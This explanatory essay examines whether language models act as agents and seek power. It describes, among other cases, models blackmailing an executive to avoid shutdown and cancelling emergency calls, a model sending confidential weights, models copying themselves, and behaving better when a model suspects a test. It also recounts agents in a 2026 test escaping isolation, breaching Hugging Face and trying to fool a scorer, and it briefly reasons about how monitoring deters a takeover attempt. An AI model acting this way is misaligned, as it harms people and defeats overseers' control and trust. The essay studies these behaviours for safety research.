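A self-fulfilling bias is an accident if its effects are not the reason the system makes the prediction. The radiotherapy model predicts poor survival because the records show it, and the retrained dispatch model predicts "police" for the same reason. The bias becomes steering when something favours a prediction because of the outcome it brings about. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the copying of successful learners favoured such predictions. The model itself could also favour them if it represented how people would react and chose the answer that made them easier to predict, and only in that case would it have agency.

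A company can also use a model that has no goals of its own to steer people deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms whose predictions have enough influence can push people towards more profitable outcomes.

Researchers could help distinguish accident from steering by changing which outcome is easier to predict. In the survival example, suppose a better treatment raises survival among treated patients from 50% to 95%. If a hospital had settled on predicting 0.1 by accident, it would keep withholding treatment, because its records would look the same as before. A process that favoured 0.1 for its low loss would switch to 0.95, provided it tried both forecasts. To test whether the model itself was steering, researchers could stop all training and selection, tell the model about the new treatment and ask for a forecast. Since 0.95 is also a correct forecast, a switch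 would be evidence of steering by the model only if it kept choosing the more predictable outcome across many such questions.

Developers can also reduce the opportunity for steering, for example by having the model predict survival separately with and without treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if a forecast affects patients only through the choice of treatment, neither probability depends on the forecast. Doctors would also learn how much difference treatment makes, which is what they most need to know.

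A model could still gain by influencing which treatment doctors choose, since nobody can check its forecast for the option they reject. If outcomes are easier to predict without treatment, it could understate the treatment's benefit so that doctors withhold it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several predictors compete, so that one gains only when another loses. Making outcomes easier to predict would then improve every predictor's accuracy without giving any of them an advantage. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, would instead keep the effects of deployed predictions out of training.

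Whether the bias arose by accident or by steering matters most when someone tries to correct it. If the hospital in the original survival example treated some patients despite a forecast of 0.1, half of them would survive. A model retrained on those patients would predict 0.5, doctors would start treating everyone, and the accidental bias would be gone. But a company that kept choosing the model with the lowest loss would go back to the one that predicts 0.1.

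## Whether a text predictor can act as if it had goals

When a company keeps whichever model has the lowest loss, low loss is the company's goal, and the model itself may have no goals. Some models still behave as if they had them. A base model is trained only to predict the next token accurately, so goal-like behaviour must come from the text it predicts, from how it makes its predictions, or from something developers add later.

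### Routes from prediction to goal-like behaviour

The simplest way for a text predictor to act as if it had goals is to imitate people who have them. Much of the text that models learn from shows people pursuing goals, such as a negotiator's emails or a general's orders. If a base model continues a conversation in which a salesman is trying to close a deal, the most likely next lines are more attempts to close it. If a scaffold sends those lines to real customers, they will be pressured to buy, even if the model has no interest in the sale.

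A user can also describe an outcome and have the model fill in what led to it. Suppose the prompt is "The hospital halved its waiting list because, a year earlier, it had". A good predictor then weighs how often each action leads to that outcome, as well as how common the action is:

P(action | outcome) = P(outcome | action) × P(action) / P(outcome)

Suppose that 90% of hospitals in the training text respond to long waiting lists by hiring staff, which halves the list 10% of the time. The other 10% strike patients off the list, which halves it 80% of the time. If the prompt mentions no outcome, striking patients off has a probability of 0.1. If the prompt states that the list halved, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. A manager who followed the model's suggestion would then have an almost even chance of denying patients treatment, although the model is still only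 predicting. An agent that aimed only to shorten the list would strike patients off every time. Predicting from a stated outcome has a weaker effect, but it also makes striking patients off more likely, and the effect grows if honest methods rarely achieve the outcome.

A third possibility is that the model plans internally. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it might predict better if it estimated which computations would help and did those. Training would then favour this planning, which the model might also use for purposes other than prediction. At the extreme, a model could have some unrelated goal and predict well only so that developers would leave it unchanged. This possibility is the most speculative and the hardest to rule out by testing, because such a model would also have a reason to do well in tests.

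Finally, developers can train a model by rewarding it for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This training strengthens whatever produces those results, whether that is imitation of a persistent programmer, internal planning or something new.

A base model can imitate agents and fill in the causes of stated outcomes when given a suitable prompt. It might also plan internally, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out. By definition, it has not been trained with rewards, though it can imitate chatbots that have been if its training text includes their answers. Software can give any of these models a goal by asking the model to predict the results of several actions, then carrying out the action with the best predicted result. The whole system then has agency, even if the model only predicts.

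### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a text predictor can plan ahead comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Before the model starts a line of verse, it represents words that could rhyme at the end, and these words then shape the whole line.

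A pure predictor has good reason to do this. Poets often build a line towards its rhyme, so a guess about the last word helps to predict the earlier ones:

P(next word) = sum over possible endings of P(ending) × P(next word | ending)

Suppose a line will end in "night" with probability 0.7 or "fight" with probability 0.3. If "dark" comes next in 20% of lines that end in "night" and 2% of lines that end in "fight", the probability of "dark" is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 15%. A model that ignored the ending would miss its connection to the next word.

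The finding shows that a model can represent a later part of its own output and use it to choose earlier words. This is agency in a very narrow sense, because the outcome is a word on the page and has nothing to do with the reader. But the same pattern can mislead people. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, compared the rhymes with an arithmetic example in which Claude started from the number the calculation should reach and then wrote steps leading to it. A user could not rely on those steps to check the answer, because Claude wrote them to fit it.

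Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, so these examples don't establish that a base model plans.

### Whose goals they are

People who agree about what a model does may still disagree about whether it has goals. *Simulators* (2022), a widely read essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern how agents behave but are not agents themselves. In this view, the model simulates characters, and any goals belong to them. The same model can write characters with very different goals, such as a devoted nurse and a swindler.

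Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Many different characters could fit the conversation so far. They don't find this reassuring, because a person who sends money to a chatbot playing a swindler still loses the money.

One of their examples is a guessing game in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. It may not have settled on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, the object may change. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a similar game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt asked a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", its later answers were spread across the options, so the request had not made it settle on one. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the model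 gave that option about 99.9% probability. When software sampled an answer and wrote it into the conversation, later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

A rival view is that a model has goals of its own, which persist when the prompt and the character it plays change. Reward training makes this more plausible, because it can favour the same kind of result across thousands of different prompts. The strongest evidence for such a goal would be outputs that consistently favour one kind of result that no prompt had requested.

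A third view is that talk of goals misdescribes the model, as it would a calculator. Shkolnikov imagines one coin flip that determines whether a system announces that it will trade on inside information, and another that determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces the trade and then doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up although neither coin is concealing anything. A single deceptive answer from a language model could likewise come up by chance, even though a truthful answer was more probable. This objection is weaker when the model gives the deceptive answer the higher probability, which researchers can check in an open model.

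### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This proposed test doesn't require finding a goal inside the system. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

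Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Because the mouse adapts to both changes, it is choosing a direction in order to get the cheese.

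Whether a system passes the test for agency depends on what is counted as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together pass the test, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to the consequences of actions, whereas the finished model generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

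To apply the test to a base model, suppose the police in the earlier example start sending a nurse to every mental health call, so that their visits no longer injure anyone. Given the same prompt, the base model still gives "police" a probability of 0.55, and retraining it on the same text would not change that figure. The base model therefore fails the test for effects on the world, even when its training is included. Its training does adapt to how developers score predictions, so the training process could count as an agent that aims at accuracy.

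The question gets harder if the prompt includes the news about the nurses. The probability of "police" may then rise, because people who knew about the nurses would recommend the police more readily. This looks like adaptation, but it may reflect the aims of the character giving the advice rather than a goal of the model's own. If the prompt instead described an adviser who wanted to hurt the man, the same news could lower the probability of "police". Researchers could therefore repeat the test with different characters. The simulator reading explains the response to the news well if that response reverses with the character's aims. If the model favours the same outcome whoever is speaking, it may have a goal of its own.

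A model that developers have rewarded for completing programming tasks is much closer to an agent. If a command that used to save files started deleting them, further training would teach the model to avoid the command, so the model and its training together pass the test. The finished model may also pass without further training, because the result of each command becomes part of the text it reads. If that text shows that its files have disappeared and the model switches to another command, it has adapted within a single task.

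Shkolnikov tried something similar with a fictional trader who had received inside information. The models had to say whether the trader had received any before a merger announcement. With no money at stake, Gemma was 33 percentage points more likely to conceal the information if the trader's manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen was 13 points more likely. Concealment can mislead only a manager who doesn't know, so the models were responding to something relevant to deception. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively.

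Shkolnikov then gave the trader the objective of maximising returns and varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit the gains. A model pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment costs money. Instead, the objective made both models more inclined to conceal in both cases. Gemma's inclination rose by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and 3 when it forfeited them, and Qwen's rose by 9 and 4. The models may have associated a profit-seeking trader with secrecy without working out what secrecy would achieve. However, Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models understood which answer cost money fell below standard, so they may also have missed this.

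Shkolnikov reserves the word "agency" for systems whose objective is their own, and argues that no existing experiment on deception has shown that a language model has such an objective. The same argument covers a real incident from July 2026, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov sees the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control problem, but not of malicious agency, because the prompt supplied the objective and other software kept the models running.

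Requiring a goal to originate in the model is a stricter standard than requiring the model to choose actions for their expected outcomes. A burglar who works for someone else still looks for an open window when the door is locked, even though the goal is his employer's. The source of the goal matters most for preventing the harm from happening again. If the goal comes only from the prompt, changing the prompt should remove it, but a goal acquired in training could reappear under other instructions.

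### Why a world model does not make an agent

A system that adapts to the consequences of its actions needs some way to predict those consequences. Researchers often call this a world model, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, covering video generators and learned simulators, among other things. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term for a mathematical model of consequences, which estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

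They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain such an estimate. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, where it can see the current state and get from any state to any other. For each goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

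The proof recovers the agent's world model from its choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. An observer could offer the agent two goals, one in which the door opens at most seven times in ten presses and one in which it opens more than seven times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the cutoff of seven and seeing where the agent's choice switches, the observer can estimate the probability that the door opens.

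If the true probability of a result is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the limit is still 0.07 if it can handle goals of up to 1,001 steps. An agent therefore needs an accurate world model to pursue long goals, even if it often fails.

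The guarantee is much weaker for rare accidents. If an action injures someone 1% of the time, the limit on the error for 101 steps and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of 0.01, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still contain no sign that the accident can happen.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a model with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to worlds the agent can't fully observe and to agents less general than the original theorem required.

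The theorem shows that a system that achieves goals has a world model, not that a system with a world model is an agent. In the same way, anyone who can drive to any address in a city must know its streets, but a street map can't drive. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid building agents by building passive oracles, which they describe as essentially world models. They also stress that the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model for planning.

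The theorem doesn't settle what a base model contains either, because a base model predicts text and has no track record of achieving the goals people give it. Separate evidence suggests that language models represent facts about the world. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "Texas" before answering "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues could manipulate that intermediate step. A model of consequences would also have to represent what an action changes.

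The theorem links two of the questions about harm, agency and foresight, because a system that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned what its actions usually do. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next moment need not have learned a world model, so an agent can pursue immediate goals without foresight.

### A goal in conflict with a harm

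*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) reports experiments in which both goals and consequences mattered. The experiments followed up earlier work in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The only model tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is a post-trained open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the results can't show what prediction alone would produce or how other post-trained models behave.

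They wrote 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, and 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts. In each prompt, they told the model that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. The model had to answer with one of two letters, one for performing the action and the other for refusing and losing the goal.

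A language model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit margin is the score for the harmful letter minus the score for the refusal letter. If the margin is d and only these two letters are allowed, the probability of the harmful one is:

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of −2 means 12%. Jaipersaud and Creager averaged the margin over five wordings and both orders of the options, in case the model was more likely to choose a particular letter.

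They wanted to know whether two simple quantities could predict these margins. In separate prompts, they had the model compare pairs of goals for which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms for which would be worse to carry out. These comparisons gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H, without ever pairing a goal with a harm. They then fitted the following equation, in which a, b and c are constants:

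margin ≈ a + bG − cH

For conflicts left out of the fitting, the equation explained 56% of the variation in the margin. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the total only to 59%, so the effects of importance and severity are mostly additive. As with the odds ratios in the hotline experiment, the same shift in the margin changes the probability of harm more when the model is close to an even choice. A goal that adds 3 to the margin raises a 2% probability of harm to 27%, and a 50% probability to 95%.

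Jaipersaud and Creager also checked whether the model was especially reluctant to cause certain categories of harm, such as deception or coercion. Adjusting for the category improved the predictions very little. They found no sign that the model treated any of these categories as off limits no matter how important the goal was. People sometimes reason the same way, and many would send a false message to save 100 lives. The danger is that a model may misjudge what is at stake, or that someone may give it a goal that only sounds important.

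### From a letter to an action

Choosing a letter has no effect unless something acts on the choice. In the next experiment, the model gave its letter and then had to carry out or decline the harmful action by issuing a tool call, which is text that software can execute. The setting was fictional, so nobody was at risk. In some runs, software sampled the letter from the model's probabilities, and in others the researchers inserted it.

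In this setting, the single-token choice almost perfectly predicted the action. The model made the harmful call about 98% of the time after a harmful letter was inserted, compared with about 3% after a refusal was inserted. If w is the probability of the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful call is therefore roughly 0.034 + 0.947w.

This held even when the inserted letter was one that the model would rarely have produced. The prompt allowed the model to reconsider, and if it had a steady aversion to the harm, it should have reversed the choice that the researchers had made for it, but it almost never did. That fits the simulator reading, since the most likely continuation of a conversation in which someone has agreed to do something is that they do it. Shkolnikov's models also stuck to an answer once it was in the text. But post-training can also teach a model to be consistent, so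 the result doesn't show that prediction alone was responsible. Either way, anyone who can write into the model's side of a conversation may be able to control what it does next.

The letter was a much poorer guide to the model's actions once the researchers added a detailed story. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending confidential model weights (the parameters of an AI model) to an outside party. The letter for the harmful option had a probability of 0.84 in the short version, but below 0.001 in a story about a company and an accreditation panel. Yet when the model described its next action in its own words or made a tool call, it sent the weights in all ten attempts in each format.

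The wording may explain this reversal. The two-letter question described the harm as a transfer of proprietary weights to an unauthorised party, whereas the model, writing freely, proposed sending a "checkpoint bundle" to the panel's "evidence mailbox". The chatbots that Azeem and colleagues tested were also sensitive to wording. Across 94 conflicts that the researchers turned into stories, the average probability of the harmful letter was 0.375. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time in free text and 74% of the time with a tool call. A safety test that asks only for a letter could therefore badly underestimate how often a model will choose a harmful action when it has tools.

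### When the model has to find out the facts

Jaipersaud and Creager then placed the same 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model could read messages and take actions over several turns. In one version, all the messages were open and a note named the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. A second version left out the note, so the model had to infer which action would work. In the third, the model also had to find and open the messages. The table gives the percentage of 1,880 runs with each outcome. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

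| What the model received | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open messages and a note naming the action | 45 | 32 | 23 |
| Open messages only | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| Unopened messages | 3 | 13 | 84 |

When the messages were unopened and the model had to discover more for itself, it caused harm less often, but it also refused less often. In most runs it neither took the harmful action nor declined it. These runs include ones where it took a harmless action or referred the matter to someone else, and very few of them ran out of turns. Reporting only the 3% harm rate could suggest that the model had considered the harm and rejected it.

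A more capable model might find the messages and work out the connection more often. Whether it would then do more harm depends on what it does once it understands the conflict. Among runs that ended in either harm or refusal, the harmful share was 59% with the note, 43% without it, and 18% with unopened messages. This suggests that having to discover the conflict did more than prevent the model from reaching a decision. But the share may not fall in this way for other goals and harms. The labels are also uncertain, since an author who checked 30 runs agreed with the automated labels on only 25.

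The runs without a note are the best evidence here that the model represented consequences, because it had to work out from the messages which action would preserve the goal. It is less clear that the model acted in order to preserve the goal. It was more likely to cause harm when the goal was more important, as we would expect if it chose actions for their outcomes. But characters in stories also do worse things when more is at stake, so a model only continuing a story could show the same pattern.

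A more direct version of the test by Kenton and colleagues would keep the goal and the harm the same and change only whether the harmful action protects the goal. If the model still chose the action when it no longer protected the goal, protecting the goal could not be the reason. Alibaba has also released the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, and running both versions with several characters would help show whether post-training created the behaviour or strengthened something the base model could already imitate.

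## Instrumental convergence and the blackmail experiments

Jaipersaud and Creager gave their model a goal to protect, and in the simplest version they also told it which harmful action would protect that goal. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a capable agent would look for such actions without being told. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis in its usual form in 2012. He argued that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

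A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. An AI that runs a warehouse and one that translates novels have different final goals, but neither can finish its work if someone switches it off, and both could work faster with more computers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computing equipment to do it, though it had nothing against the people living there.

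Critics replied that such stories project human instincts onto machines. Animals fear death because that fear helped their ancestors survive, but a program has no such history.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for an argument that doesn't rely on instincts. In a small example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left one switches it off for good, and the right one leads to a corridor where it can take any one of three permanent jobs. Each of these four end states has a reward, a number for how well it serves the agent's goal, and the agent heads for the highest. Since we don't know the goal, we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent goes right three times in four.

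With n jobs, the probability of going right is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 jobs. Being off is only one of many end states, and most goals are better served by one of the others. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent fears being off.

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, provided that ties are negligible. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The largest lands on the "off" state in 6 of them and on a job in the other 18. If a set of rewards sends the agent left, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a job sends it right, so at least half of the rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the side with more options. Turner and colleagues prove their general result by similar swaps.

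They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent that cares only about where it ends up, this amounts to:

power of a position = average, over possible goals, of the highest reward the agent can reach from there

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of k rewards averages k/(k + 1). The "off" state therefore has a power of 1/2, and the corridor has a power of 3/4. The full definition also covers agents that prefer earlier rewards and leaves out the reward for the current position, which the agent can't change.

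The option that gives an agent more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a case in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice only one time in three. This can happen when gaining power takes longer. Suppose a long route leads to three end states and a short route leads to only two of them. An agent that even slightly prefers to arrive sooner will take the long route only if the end state missing from the short route is the best of the three.

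### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents that care about the future and always choose optimally in a world with a finite number of states. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent that values only the next reward is equally likely to take either path, because the extra options come too late to affect its choice.

The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For example, such an agent would avoid dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man under most sets of rewards, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

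Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for such systems too, but have not proved it. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

Another assumption behind "most goals" is that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. Suppose they fix the reward for being off at 0.9, while the rewards for the three jobs are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent now goes right only if at least one job has a reward above 0.9. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, down from 75%. With 30 jobs, however, it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The developers could prevent this by giving the "off" state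 the highest possible reward, but then the agent would switch itself off at the first opportunity and do no work.

### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues supports only a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

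The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a related result, which Thorstad summarises. If we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it to preserve its options, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance, but not much else. These tendencies differ from a desire for control, as the two doors illustrate. The agent goes right three times in four, but it ends up in any particular job only one time in four, as often as it ends up off. If one of the jobs is ruling the world, a random goal is no more likely to lead there than to the "off" state.

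However, money, computers and access to other systems can each help an agent reach many different end states, so agents with a wide range of goals could have reason to acquire them, even if hardly any had reason to rule the world. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on who already controls those resources and how the agent tries to get them.

The argument Thorstad criticizes is also one for a global catastrophe, and an argument for smaller harms needs less support. A tendency to avoid shutdown may be enough to make an agent injure one technician to stay switched on, even if it wants nothing from the rest of humanity.

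He also objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about designers, so it shows at most that they should use some judgement. The calculation with the fixed reward of 0.9 partly supports him, since a sensible choice of reward made a large difference when there were three jobs. But it also shows that a reward can work in a simple setting and fail when an agent has more options. Developers also don't fully control the behaviour their training produces, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update.

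Thorstad also objects that the agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. Existing models reproduce many human moral judgements, so a far more capable one would presumably understand that disempowering people is wrong. This is a good reason to doubt any argument that depends on a misunderstanding, but it is less persuasive against an agent that understands and doesn't care. Thorstad accepts that understanding morality is separate from being motivated by it, and asks for an argument that AI agents would lack that motivation. Mathematics can't supply one, because the answer depends on how real systems behave.

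### When a bias works as a goal

The theorem applies only to systems that compare outcomes. The text predictor in the police example produces the same output whether or not it will still be running tomorrow, so its ten-point bias gives it no reason to stop anyone from switching it off, and neither would a 50-point bias.

Now suppose reward training has turned the bias into a goal, so the call centre has an agent that chooses its actions to get police sent to members of the group. If dispatchers follow its advice half the time, it achieves its goal half the time. If it controlled the dispatch system, it would achieve its goal every time, so it has a reason to seek that control. An agent with the opposite goal, keeping police away from the group, would have the same reason.

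Better monitoring can deter such an agent from trying to take control. Suppose the call centre catches an attempt with probability q and then switches the agent off before it can send anyone. The agent succeeds with probability 1 − q if it makes the attempt and 1/2 if it continues to give advice, so it will make the attempt only if q is less than 1/2. However, the agent would also gain from weakening the monitoring.

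The same distinction applies to sycophancy. A chatbot that merely tends to agree has no reason to seek power over its user, but an agent that aimed to keep a user's approval for months would have a reason to discourage the user from talking to friends who might criticise the agent.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study led by Aengus Lynch that tested whether language models would harm people in situations like these. It covered 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company, and its instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness.

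The company's emails showed that its strategy was moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to do anything with this information. It could send messages, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown.

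Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rate was much lower for Llama 4 Maverick (12%) and OpenAI's o3 (9%), which were tested on adapted versions of the scenario.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room, where dangerous heat and too little oxygen triggered an automatic call to the emergency services. The models could cancel the call, and many did. The researchers deliberately made this scenario more contrived than the first, but it closely resembles the cancelled emergency dispatch in the later study of goals and harms.

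The team then varied the two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and the conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Models still blackmailed the executive when they faced the threat without the conflict. In another scenario, a conflict over goals led models to leak confidential documents to a competitor even when nobody threatened to replace them. With neither pressure, the models behaved properly, so access to compromising information was not enough to produce blackmail.

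These comparisons only partly fit instrumental convergence. The thesis predicts the leaks, since they served the assigned goal. Blackmail without a conflict is harder to explain. If a successor would serve the goal equally well, an agent that cared only about the goal would have no reason to prevent its replacement. Either the models assumed that the successor would do worse, or something other than the goal caused the blackmail.

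### Contrived scenes, fiction and tests

One possible explanation is that the model is continuing a familiar kind of story. Language models are trained on many stories in which someone threatens a machine and the machine fights back, and a scenario with a deadline, a secret affair and a single vulnerable executive resembles the opening of one. If this explanation is right, the behavior should depend on such cues, whereas an agent protecting its goal should look for ways to do so in dull surroundings too.

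The scenario was contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that it had placed the important facts unusually close together and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic also had no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The 96% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. In the study of goals and harms, harmful actions became rare once the model had to find the facts itself.

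A contrived test can still reveal whether a safeguard fails under pressure. Developers had trained these models to refuse harmful requests, but that training did not reliably stop them from taking harmful actions that no one had requested. Anthropic also tried explicit instructions not to endanger people or use private information as leverage, which reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

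Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. If suspicion makes the model behave better, tests will underestimate the danger. This comparison can't establish that suspicion caused the difference, because whatever led the model to take the scenario seriously in some runs may also have led it to blackmail. A better experiment would randomly assign evidence that the scenario was real or artificial, and compare the blackmail rates.

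### Whether reward training makes it worse

Reward training can favour results regardless of how a model achieves them, so it might encourage instrumental goals more than training on human ratings does. Yufei He and colleagues examined this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper named after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. They gave language models tasks with opportunities to do things such as evade shutdown or copy themselves, and used another language model to judge the responses. Models trained directly on rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, showed more of this behaviour on average than models trained mainly on human ratings. One model, told to make money, tried to copy itself.

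The two groups of models differed in ways other than training method, such as capability, and a more capable model may be better at spotting that a copy of itself would be useful. The blackmail results don't show the same pattern. OpenAI trained o3 heavily on rewards for correct results, yet it blackmailed far less often than GPT-4.1, although the two models faced different versions of the scenario. Training copies of one base model in both ways and giving them identical tasks would allow a much better comparison.

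### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier in fictional settings. In July 2026, newer models caused real damage during a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

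The agents got around both restrictions. They exchanged messages through shared software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI describes the incident as a warning that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

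Investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators relied on AI systems to read most of the material, which included more than 70,000 messages and files.

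METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026) in July, had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Some tasks were impossible to solve that way.

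METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining when recruitment was at its peak, with some agents giving more than one. The system found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60%. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart.

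The agents predicted the consequences of their actions well enough to coordinate an attack, but the attack seemed worthwhile only because they were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they already had. Better foresight about the scorer might have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have cheated.

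### Whether the agents were seeking power

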